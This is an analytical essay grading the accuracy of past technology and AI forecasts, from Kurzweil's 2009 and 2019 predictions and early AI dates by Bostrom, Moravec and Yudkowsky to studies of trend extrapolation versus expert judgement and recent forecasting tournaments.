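| 3-D displays in glasses and contact lenses are a main way to communicate | Partly | No |
| People mostly use computers by gesture and speech | Yes | No |
| Factories are starting to use nanoengineered machines | No | No |
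| Virtual reality with realistic touch lets people do almost anything together | No | No |
| Paper is rare and software does most of the teaching | Yes | No |
| Blind people routinely use glasses that read and navigate for them | Yes | Partly |
| Deaf people read speech on their lenses | Yes | Partly |
| Paralysed people routinely walk and climb stairs with exoskeletons and nerve stimulation | Partly | No |
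| The vast majority of transactions involve a simulated person | Yes | No |

None of the ten predictions is fully true, and three are partly true. Some of these verdicts are debatable. For example, Kurzweil could argue that swiping a phone is a gesture, which would make the third prediction look much better. But no plausible rereading would bring the total close to seven.

Kurzweil does better in the middle column. The technology for six of the ten predictions exists, and in several cases it is sold in shops. Meta started selling glasses in September 2025 that can caption a conversation on a small display in the lens, and blind people use cheaper camera glasses to have a menu read aloud. Exoskeletons let some paralysed people walk, and Medicare, the US public health insurer, began paying for one in 2024, but very few people use them every day. In most of the six, the technology isn't used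 as widely as the prediction's "routinely" or "most" requires, and more time may not change that. Publishers still sell far more printed books than electronic ones in the United States, and people buy things by tapping a button because it's quicker than talking to a simulated shop assistant.

The sampling rule slightly disadvantaged Kurzweil, because the AI predictions come near the end of the list. He predicted that people would be starting to have relationships with artificial personalities, as companions and even lovers, and that there would be widespread reports of computers passing the Turing test, though not under conditions that experts accept. Both predictions were arguably true in 2019 and are plainly true now. Another prediction, listed between the first ten and these two, was that automated driving systems would be installed in most roads. That is still false, because today's self-driving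 cars carry their own equipment.

Some of the predictions were early. The one about wearable computers was half wrong in 2009, but computerised watches were common ten years later, and rings have followed. However, a rising score is weak evidence for the ten-year theory. Armstrong notes that most of the predictions stay true once they become true, so almost any technological optimist will look better as the years pass.

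Kurzweil predicted that by 2019 most meetings, and most contact between teachers and students, would take place at a distance. Both predictions came true in 2020, at least in countries under lockdown, because of COVID-19 and not because the technology had suddenly improved. The one about teaching stopped being true when schools reopened.

No fixed delay fits Kurzweil's life expectancy prediction. In 2001 he wrote that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's lives every year. Luu finds that US life expectancy was then rising by about 0.2 years per year, less than half the rate Kurzweil had assumed as his starting point, and that by 2016 Kurzweil had moved the date to 2029. The predicted date had moved back 18 years in 15 years. US life expectancy is still about 79.

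## Whether extrapolating trends beat judgement, as in other technology forecasts

Kurzweil's hit rates, 42% for 2009 and 24% for 2019, are hard to interpret without knowing how accurate other technology forecasters are. Researchers have graded several large collections of old forecasts, and they mostly find that people who extended a measured trend did better than people who relied on judgement. The early AI forecasters used both methods, sometimes in the same paper. Their extrapolations were also much more accurate than their judgements, but there are few of them, and they concern computer hardware, which is unusually easy to predict.

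### Method and horizon

*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues, 2013) sorted forecasts by nine attributes, such as method, time horizon, field and maturity of the technology. Only the method and the horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Forecasts based on numerical data beat those based on opinion, and short-range forecasts beat long-range ones. The project covered 310 verified forecasts, according to New Space Economy, a website about the space industry.

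Kott and Perconti (2018) report in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* that 38 to 39% of the forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of the longer ones. A forecast counted as a success if the event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side of the predicted date. For example, a 1990 prediction that a device would appear in 2000 succeeded if it appeared between 1997 and 2003.

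The rule is strict about events that come early. In 2000 Moravec expected robot vacuum cleaners in homes around 2005, and the Roomba went on sale in 2002. Most people would call that a good forecast, but it counts as a failure because the rule allows an error of only 18 months on a five-year forecast.

Carie Mullins, one of Fye's co-authors, extended the work in a 2012 report for the US Defense Department. The team extracted 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could verify 1,055 of them. Forecasts based on numerical trends were again more accurate than those based on opinion, and short-term forecasts were more accurate than long-term ones. But New Space Economy notes that the team could not build a model that predicted a forecast's accuracy from its attributes.

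*Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018) then covered only forecasts made ten or more years ahead, on population, energy and economics as well as technology. Here are the results for the five methods with more than a handful of forecasts.

| Method | Forecasts checked | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending numerical trends | 80 | 38 | 48% |
| Describing trends without numbers | 37 | 15 | 41% |
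| Models | 109 | 41 | 38% |
| Games and scenarios | 133 | 40 | 30% |
| Expert opinion | 61 | 10 | 16% |

Of the 61 forecasts based on expert opinion, 60 come from one document, a 1964 study by the research organisation RAND. The 80 forecasts based on numerical trends come from three documents, with success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%. The gap between the two methods would almost never arise by chance if each forecast were a separate test, but the comparison is closer to one between three documents and a single study.

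The 2018 results also differ from the earlier ones on whether success rates fall as forecasts look further ahead. Success rates were 34% at ten years, 33% at 11 to 20 years and 36% beyond that, whereas Fye's team had found a steep drop after ten years. Both used the same 30% rule, so the difference probably comes from the kinds of forecast in each sample.

Studies also disagree about what experts predict well. Fye and colleagues concluded that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen, and quantitative methods at predicting when. In the sample that Mullins tested in 2018, the predicted event eventually happened for 52 of 78 trend forecasts but only 19 of 58 expert forecasts. When the events did happen, the expert forecasts were off by ten years on average, compared with about five for the trend forecasts.

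Mullins also concluded that every method beats an uninformed guess, which would succeed 21% of the time under the study's assumptions. The results don't support that conclusion for expert opinion, which scored 17% on this test. Mullins tested whether each method was worse than guessing, and finding no evidence of that doesn't show that the method is better. Open Philanthropy commissioned the study, but its own *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds the study's model of a random guess unconvincing.

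### Why computing looks easier to predict

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each forecast on a five-point scale, and fewer than half were judged good and timely. About 80% of the computing and communications forecasts were correct, compared with about 50% or less in each of the other eight fields.

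Albright's explanation is that computers and communications equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could see where the technology was heading. No similar trend supported the forecasts of human hibernation or of mining with nuclear explosives, which were among the four the judges rated worst.

In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, Muehlhauser (2016) thinks it's hard to tell how good these results are. Nobody polled other experts in 1967 about the same 100 innovations, so there is no baseline. "Pervasive business use of computers" was one of the best-rated forecasts, but it may have seemed obvious to anyone who worked with computers at the time. Many of the other forecasts were vague, and the judges disagreed greatly about how many had come true. Kahn and Wiener also wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95%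 of the estimates on the list, which Muehlhauser takes as a sign of extreme overconfidence.

Kahn and Wiener listed things that seemed likely rather than calculating dates from a curve, so Albright's result is about judgement. It suggests that judgement works much better when there is a steady trend behind it. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but they couldn't explain why from their data.

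The RAND study of 1964 predicted that by 2000 automation would have advanced from menial robot services to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Open Philanthropy asks whether that phrase would cover a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else, or one that beat people at chess. If chess is enough, Deep Blue made the forecast true in 1997, but if the phrase meant something closer to human-level AI, the forecast was badly wrong.

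Kott and Perconti found that forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in 2020 were much more accurate. They took 81 statements from five sources, one of them a novel, and had ten senior US Army scientists grade them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). The average was 0.76. Statements about information, such as sensing and electronic warfare, averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

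This looks far better than the 14% that Fye's team found for long horizons, but the scoring rules were much more lenient. A statement counted as entirely true if, by 2020, anyone had built and tested such a system, put it on sale, or started using it experimentally. It didn't matter how early the technology arrived or how few people used it. The researchers also dropped vague statements and removed caveats from the rest. Some of the remaining statements contradict each other. For example, one author expected no laser weapons on ground or air platforms, while two others expected an aircraft's laser to be able to shoot down another aircraft.

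Kurzweil wrote his predictions for 2019 in the same decade, and the volunteers rated them true or weakly true in only 24% of their judgements. But he usually predicted that people would use a technology widely. In a sample of ten of those predictions checked against 2026, none was fully true as written, but the technology existed for six. The grading rules may therefore explain much of the gap between him and the military forecasters.

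### How fast the errors should grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a trend forecast is likely to be. They collected cost records for 66 technologies, from transistors to beer, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Their model treats the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

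Here y is the natural logarithm of the cost, μ (the drift) is its average yearly change, and n is a random shock with a typical size of K. If progress is slow one year, the next year starts from the higher cost, and the cost doesn't tend to return to its old trend, so forecast errors build up over time.

Suppose a forecaster averages the last m yearly changes and extends that average τ years into the future. If the forecaster knows K, the expected squared error is

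K² × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from new shocks, and the τ²/m term comes from error in estimating the drift. The second term grows with the square of the horizon, so it eventually dominates. A long record helps a great deal, since for a 20-year forecast τ + τ²/m is 100 with five years of data and about 33 with thirty. A forecaster usually has to estimate K from the same data too, which multiplies the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3). That factor is 2 with five years of data and 1.07 with thirty.

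Farmer and Lafond tested this by pretending to stand at various past dates and making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, so the model needs a term that carries part of each year's shock into the next. With that part written as θ, the expected squared error becomes

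K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m) − 2θ] / (1 + θ²)

A value of 0.63 for θ fits the data well.

#### A 20-year forecast for transistors

For transistors, μ is −0.50 and K is 0.24. A forecaster with 30 years of data who is predicting 20 years ahead can leave the factor of 1.07 out of the calculation.

- The central forecast is a change of −0.50 × 20 = −10 in the logarithm, so the cost falls by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.
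- Without the runs, the typical error is 0.24 × √33.3 = 1.39, which is a factor of 4.
- With the runs, it is 0.24 × √61.5 = 1.88, which is a factor of 6.6.

There is about a two-thirds chance that the cost falls by a factor of 3,400 to 145,000, and a 95% chance that it falls by a factor of about 500 to 1 million.

That wide range corresponds to a small error in the date. At a drift of 0.50 a year, an error of 1.88 is less than four years of progress. Under the 30% rule, a 20-year forecast can be off by six years and still count as a success, so if the model is right, a forecast like this should succeed nearly nine times out of ten.

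Solar panels are the opposite case. Their K is 0.15 and their drift is −0.10, so the same calculation gives an error of only a factor of 3.2 in the cost. But the cost takes nearly 12 years to fall by that factor, so a forecast of the year when panels reach a certain price will probably be far off. A more precise version of Albright's explanation is that a date is easy to predict when a trend is fast compared with its noise.

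Memory chips have improved less steadily than transistors. They have a drift of −0.45 and a K of 0.38, so the typical error in a 20-year forecast is a factor of 20, or between six and seven years of progress at the trend rate. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster generally have noisier trends, but transistors are less noisy than their rate of improvement would suggest.

Wright's law, which ties a technology's cost to how much of it manufacturers have made so far, forecasts only slightly better than extending the past cost trend over time, according to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). The two methods usually err in the same direction.

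#### What Kurzweil could have extrapolated

Kurzweil's biggest hardware error shows how much the choice of drift matters. Between 1997 and 2020, the speed that a given sum could buy for neural network calculations rose about 120,000-fold, and his forecast was 70 times too high. A drift of 0.50 a year, the long-run average for transistors, gives a 99,000-fold rise, which is within about 20% of the actual increase.

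Some of that accuracy is luck, since the cost of a transistor isn't the same as the cost of a calculation. The transistor record also probably runs a few years past 1997, so the average includes some data that wasn't available then. Still, Farmer and Lafond found that forecasts improved with longer records, up to 16 years, the longest they could test properly. Kurzweil instead chose the most recent and shortest doubling time, and in his 2001 formula he assumed it would keep getting shorter.

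Their results also suggest that he should instead have forecast slower progress than the trend. At horizons beyond 11 years, progress tended to fall slightly short of the trend, though they had less data for those horizons.

Bostrom was more careful and tried two doubling times, 12 and 18 months, which lie on either side of the 17 months for transistors. They gave a range of 2015 to 2024 for when supercomputers would reach his upper estimate of the brain's computing power. If the speed of the top supercomputer improved as steadily as the cost of transistors, a ten-year range that far ahead would contain the right date about four times in five. The comparison is rough because the speed of a record-breaking supercomputer also depends on how much a government will spend on it.

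### The early AI forecasts under the same rule

The table applies the 30% rule to the main dated forecasts whose allowed period has ended. If the forecaster gave a range or a deadline, the table uses that instead. It leaves out dates for robots and superhuman intelligence that forecasters derived from computing speeds, because those forecasts use a trend in one thing to predict another.

| Forecast | Basis | Date given | What happened | Success |
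|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 1998: supercomputer at 10¹⁴ ops | Trend | 2004 to 2008 | 2005 | Yes |
| Bostrom, 1998: supercomputer at 2.5 × 10¹⁷ ops | Trend | 2015 to 2024 | 2020 | Yes |
| Moravec, 1998: 10¹⁴ ops for $1,000 | Trend | Before 2030 | 2025, at 32 bits | Yes |
| Kurzweil, 1999: supercomputer at 2 × 10¹⁶ ops | Trend | About 2010 | 2013 | Yes, just |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 10¹² ops for $1,000 | Trend | 2009 | By 2009 | Yes |
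| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ ops for $4,000 | Trend | 2019 | Not yet | No |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 10¹⁶ ops for $1,000 | Trend | 2020 | Not yet | No |
| Bostrom, 1998: brain's learning principles known | Judgement | About 2012 | Not yet | No |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology | Judgement | By 2010 | Not yet | No |
| Kurzweil, 1999: nanotube circuits in common use | Judgement | 2019 | Not yet | No |
| Bostrom, 2000: supercomputer at 10¹⁵ ops | IBM's plan | About 2005 | 2008 | No |
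| Webmind, by 2001: human-level "AI Engine" | Judgement | Mid-2002 | Never finished | No |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: AI that surpasses humans | Judgement | 2005 to 2020 | Not yet | No |
| Voss, 2007: human-level AI | Judgement | By 2017 | Not yet | No |

Five of the seven trend forecasts succeeded, compared with none of the other seven. The larger studies would suggest a difference in this direction, though the one Mullins found was smaller. How far ahead a forecast looked mattered much less. The successful forecasts looked about seven to 32 years ahead, while Webmind missed a deadline at most a couple of years away. Kurzweil's lists better fit the usual pattern of accuracy falling as forecasts look further ahead, since he scored lower at twenty years than at ten, although the volunteers allowed two extra years for the earlier list.

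If the 14 forecasts were independent, a gap this wide would arise by chance about once in a hundred tries. But the seven trend forecasts depend on only two curves, the speed of the fastest supercomputer and the price of computing. Kurzweil's two failures are nearly the same forecast made twice. Three of the failed judgement forecasts come from people describing AI they hoped to build themselves, who might have been too optimistic whatever method they used.

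The effect of the method is also hard to separate from the effect of the field. All the successes concern computer hardware, and most of the failures concern AI software, brains or nanotechnology, which may be harder to predict. Comparing a trend and a judgement about the same thing would be fairer, and this is possible in three cases.

**Supercomputers.** For 10¹⁵ ops, Bostrom's doubling times gave 2007 to 2012 and IBM's plans gave 2005. The right year was 2008.

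**Nanotechnology.** The graph that Yudkowsky dismissed as obsolete pointed to about 2035, which is still open. His own guess of 2010 has failed.

In 1996, Yudkowsky extrapolated computing trends to predict human-level AI in 2021. He later predicted 2008 or 2010 because he trusted his own AI design. All three dates have passed without human-level AI, but the trend-based date was the closest, and under the 30% rule it could still count as correct if human-level AI arrives by 2028.

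Extrapolating the trend gave a more accurate date than judgement in all three cases. It also gave a later date each time, so it may have helped mainly by offsetting forecasters' excitement about recent news. A forecaster who ignored trends and added ten years to every guess might have done about as well.

Adjusting a trend by judgement can also make a forecast too cautious. Cotra, for example, cut the measured rate of progress in algorithms by more than half, but the actual rate was higher than the measured one. Mullins cites a 1983 study by Carbone and colleagues in which quantitative forecasts also became less accurate after experts revised them.

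Extrapolation did much worse when forecasters used a trend in one thing to predict another. Moravec expected robots with the general competence of a lizard by 2010 because computers would be fast enough. Computers did become fast enough, but no such robots appeared. Vinge's thirty-year deadline for superhuman intelligence also relied largely on hardware trends, and it passed in 2023. None of the large studies tests this kind of forecast separately, although nearly all predicted dates for human-level AI depend on it. A good record of predicting computer speed is therefore only weak evidence for those dates.

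Judgement did better on questions without a date. Moravec expected programs that learn to replace hand-written ones, and Bostrom expected companies to pay for each step towards superintelligence. Both were right, which fits what Fye and colleagues concluded, that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when. But people remember these forecasts partly because they came true, and the same group of forecasters expected molecular nanotechnology just as confidently.

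All these success rates leave out developments that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti call this a major limitation of their study, and they consider missing a technology just as serious as forecasting one that never appears. In AI, the largest omission was the growth in spending. Someone who predicted the price of computing perfectly but assumed constant budgets would have dated today's largest training runs decades too late.

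## Whether expertise and confidence went with accuracy

Neither a forecaster's credentials nor their confidence was a reliable guide to the accuracy of early AI forecasts, and research on older predictions gave little reason to expect otherwise. People often rely on these cues when they can't check how someone arrived at a forecast.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions about technology with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the relevant field wasn't related to it. Predictions of change were about as accurate as predictions of no change. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Similarly, Kurzweil often foresaw a device but overestimated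 how many people would use it.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found much the same in politics. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 forecasts over two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, these experts did little better than chance, and worse than simple formulas that extended past trends. How they thought mattered more than their qualifications. Those who drew on many ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, were more accurate than hedgehogs, who explained everything through one big idea. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts in their own subjects.

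Specialists weren't always the most accurate of the early AI forecasters either. Moravec, the only roboticist among the main six, did well on the price of computing but badly on robots. Bostrom, a philosopher, gave the most accurate dates for supercomputers. Kurzweil, who applied his law of accelerating returns to nearly everything, looks like one of Tetlock's hedgehogs. But it's easy to call people hedgehogs after they've been wrong, and six people are too few to test the idea.

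### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, argued that experts should find it particularly hard to predict when AI will arrive. Experts do best at tasks they can repeat often and break into parts, and that give them quick feedback. Someone who predicted in 1999 that AI would match people by 2029 would have to wait thirty years to find out whether they were right.

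They also distinguished hard work from insight. Managers can roughly estimate how long a video game will take to make, but nobody can say when someone will have a new idea. They gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, whose age suggested to them that a proof probably wasn't close. A proof arrived fourteen years later, with AI's help. They objected that forecasts based on computing speed, including Bostrom's, assume AI requires only work, without showing that it needs no new ideas. The objection is a good one, though slightly unfair to Bostrom, who expected neuroscience to supply the ideas.

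*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, the 2014 follow-up by Armstrong and colleagues, discusses two early predictions about AI. In 1955, several founders of the field proposed a workshop at Dartmouth College and expected significant progress in a single summer. In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, argued that the field was in serious trouble. The founders should have been the more reliable forecasters, but Dreyfus was much closer to the truth.

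To look for expert skill more systematically, Armstrong and Sotala used the 95 predictions in the MIRI collection that gave dates for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year to which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer in a survey. If someone had given a date only for AI that was less than human-level or superhuman, he used that date unchanged. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030, for example, became 2017.

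The predicted dates differed widely, often by fifty years. The most common gap between a prediction and its predicted date was 16 to 25 years, which covered 21 of the 62 predictions in the "expert" group and 13 of the 33 others. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else and were probably repeating old mistakes.

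The comparison with failed predictions is weaker than it looks, because a prediction from the 1960s could have failed by 2012 only if it gave a fairly short wait. The failed predictions were therefore bound to skew toward short waits.

A date about twenty years away is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make their work seem important but too distant to embarrass them before they retire. Some of the best-known forecasts fit this pattern. In 1996 Yudkowsky gave a date 25 years away, and in 2005 Kurzweil repeated his prediction of 2029, then 24 years away. Moravec's 1999 forecast of human-level robots was an exception, at 41 years. The pattern doesn't prove that the dates were wrong. The median year in the collection was 2030, which looks quite reasonable in 2026. Someone who always predicts "twenty years" will be right once, twenty years before the event, and that may have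 been around 2010.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which holds that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, just in time to save them from death. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12, or 22%, fell within five years of the expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly over the thirty years on either side of the expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that range, so if there was any such tendency, it was small. AI Impacts later tested the law differently in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*. If the law were true, older people should predict shorter waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, practically zero.

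### The spreadsheet error

The finding about experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data didn't record who was an expert. One of the eight columns describing how each person had reached a prediction was labelled "expert authority", and it marked 62 predictions, the same number as the supposed experts. It covered experts who gave a date without explaining it and non-experts who relied on what experts said. Experts who used a model or an argument went into the other group.

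As a result, Kurzweil, Moravec and I. J. Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Goertzel counted as a non-expert, while the journalist Brad Darrach counted as an expert. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, agreed that the conclusion was flawed and blamed a misunderstanding about what the data meant. Grace had found the error because the two authors published their spreadsheet, but they had already repeated the claim in the 2014 paper.

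Armstrong redid the analysis with four groups that AI Impacts had defined. "AGI researchers" are people who work explicitly on artificial general intelligence, AI with human-like breadth. The last column comes from AI Impacts' edited version of the data, which has 65 predictions after the removal of surveys, duplicates and some biased entries.

| Group | Predicted a wait of 10 to 25 years | Predicted more than 75 years | Median date, predictions since 2000 |
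|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 2051 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 2030 |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% | 2101 |

The groups did differ, but their median dates come from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers and six people in each of the other two groups.

If human-level AI arrives around 2030, the predictions of AGI researchers and futurists will have been about two decades closer than those of mainstream AI researchers. This still wouldn't show that they understood the subject better. People who think AI is close are more likely to start working on it, and Goertzel and Voss, who belonged to the same group, predicted dates that turned out to be wrong.

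### Three science fiction writers

Casual forecasts provide a useful comparison. Karnofsky asked the consultancy Arb Research to grade predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, often called the "Big Three" of mid-century science fiction. He chose them because they thought a lot about the future but were famous for their stories, so they hadn't been selected for accuracy.

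Arb searched 475 files, about a third of the writers' nonfiction, and ignored the fiction. Contractors marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to base it on). Nearly all the predictions were for at least 30 years ahead. Most had no clear date, so Arb usually used the author's average horizon. The table leaves out ambiguous predictions, and "difficult" means a rating of 4 or 5.

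| Writer | All predictions | Technology only | Difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 14 of 24 (58%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 1 of 17 (6%) |

Counting the ambiguous predictions as failures lowers the overall rates to 35%, 40% and 28%.

Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents on their phone screens and only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars, but he also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Clarke's successes were less surprising than Asimov's, and he too made mistakes. In 1949 he thought robot explorers would be all over Mars by about 1983. Heinlein had few successes, and some of them were predictions that something impossible, such as time travel, wouldn't happen.

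All three were more accurate about what technology would be able to do than about how it would affect the economy or culture, as Wise's results would suggest. Asimov was right on only 12 of 37 predictions about these effects, or 32%.

Karnofsky calls the overall record "fine". He had an interest in that answer because he was defending his own long-range AI forecasts, but he published the individual predictions so readers could disagree. Kurzweil, who forecast for a living, did no better than the novelists. If we also leave out undecided marks, the volunteers judged 48% of his predictions for 2009 and about 26% of those for 2019 to be correct. The comparison is a little hard on him, because he committed to dates.

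### How sure they sounded

Karnofsky concludes from these studies that forecasters often get a respectable 40 to 50% of their interesting predictions right, but that some look foolish afterwards because they presented those predictions with great confidence.

Bostrom mostly gave ranges and said when he was guessing. Kurzweil preferred exact years, and he later graded his own predictions far more generously than the volunteers who assessed them. Yudkowsky gave a range for superhuman AI but named 2008 or 2010 as the likely years.

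The width of a predicted range matters less than how well it suits the subject. Bostrom's two ranges for supercomputers were only four and nine years wide, and both contained the right year. Supercomputer speed followed a steady trend, so narrow ranges were reasonable. Yudkowsky's range for AI was fifteen years wide, and all of it has passed without the AI he predicted. Nobody had a comparable trend for AI software, so a range that reflected the uncertainty in 2001 would have covered many decades.

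Forecasts stated as probabilities can be tested more strictly with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). A perfect forecast scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In 1999 Yudkowsky gave nanotechnology a more than 70% chance of arriving between 2003 and 2015. It didn't, so his forecast scores worse than 0.49. Bostrom's "less than 50%" for superintelligence by 2033 will score better than 0.25 if superintelligence hasn't arrived by then, and worse if it has.

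As a group, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted nearer-term milestones only slightly better than if they had given every one a 50% chance. Their Brier score was 0.21, according to a Rethink Priorities blog post, where lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The post's author had to make some subjective judgements about which milestones AI had reached.

### The argument over Yudkowsky's record

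Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, made the fullest case that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident. By 2022 Yudkowsky thought AI was almost certain to kill everyone, and many newcomers to the subject were accepting his estimate on trust. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel argued that they shouldn't give it more weight than the estimates of other people who had studied the problem for years.

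Garfinkel's two clearest examples were Yudkowsky's failed predictions of when nanotechnology and AI would arrive. He also included Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate and two more recent cases in which he thought Yudkowsky had treated incomplete arguments about AI risk as nearly decisive. In the early 2010s Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at around 50%, and Garfinkel thought the arguments of that time depended too much on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities. The nanotechnology case mattered most to Garfinkel because it closely resembled the later warning about AI. Yudkowsky had already expected one emerging technology to kill everyone within about a decade.

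Critics replied that Garfinkel had picked the worst examples, and one said they could write a more damaging post about any other leading figure in the movement. Garfinkel had himself called the examples "cherry-picked". He later said he had chosen the ones that came to mind first, and admitted that he hadn't properly defended his conclusion about whom to trust. The objection has some force against his general portrait of Yudkowsky, but less against his criticism of Yudkowsky's predicted dates, because the forecasts from 1996, 1999, 2001 and 2002 all failed and a fuller list wouldn't change that.

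Another objection was that Yudkowsky was about twenty at the time, an age when everybody holds silly opinions. The critic who made it compared the nanotechnology essay to schoolwork, and pointed out that Yudkowsky had called the AI dates only a guess and had since disowned his early writing. Garfinkel answered that most students don't found an institute and spend years on a school essay. Yudkowsky's youth is a good reason to discount the examples, but the predictions are still part of his record even though he has disowned them.

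Yudkowsky's defenders also thought he deserved credit for taking AI risk seriously when few others had. One wrote that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, since people who never make bold claims have nothing to be wrong about. Garfinkel accepted this but thought someone could be unusually good at finding important ideas and still be bad at putting probabilities on them.

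Some of the credit also belongs to Bostrom. A commenter pointed to a December 1998 exchange on the Extropians list in which Yudkowsky argued for letting a superintelligent AI choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that an AI could be highly intelligent without being motivated to act morally, which later became one of the central ideas in Yudkowsky's own warnings.

Garfinkel's case about Yudkowsky's predicted dates is convincing. It shows much less about whether Yudkowsky is right about the danger, because a person can misjudge when a machine will arrive and still be right about what it will do. Yudkowsky has since said that naming particular years harms clear thinking, so his later views will be harder to score.

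### From too early to too late

Most of the early forecasters who missed expected AI too soon. In the 2020s, most forecasters have made the opposite mistake.

The best evidence comes from a 2022 tournament that rewarded accurate forecasts about threats to humanity. The 169 participants were either experts in a relevant field or superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about world events. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probabilities participants assigned to four AI results that later happened.

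| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

These four surprises are nearly a single one, because the same improvement in language models caused them all. It was still a large surprise, and the people with the best general forecasting records were the most surprised.

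Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two very simple methods, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The group's median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts, though still not clearly better than extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions also had no clear relation to how dangerous people thought AI or anything else would be by 2100, so it couldn't be used to decide whose long-range fears to believe.

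In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned questions about AI progress on Metaculus, and 69 of the 111 had clear answers by June 2023 (Open Philanthropy, 2023). According to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, forecasters overestimated growth in computing and in the number of research papers, but underestimated progress on benchmarks.

The institute also regularly surveys a panel of experts. In the second survey, held in August and September 2025 and described in Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), it asked when AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem. The seven Millennium Prize problems are famous questions in mathematics, each with a million-dollar prize. According to AIgazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, the panel gave a 20% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2040. By the end of November 2026, AI had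 solved or substantially helped to solve two of the problems, the Navier-Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. One question was about the length of software tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a new Anthropic model.

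The same experts were still cautious about the long run. The survey defined artificial general intelligence as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all the non-physical work in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such AI existed. Assuming that happened, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying 80% by 25% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, ten years after Kurzweil's date for human-level AI.

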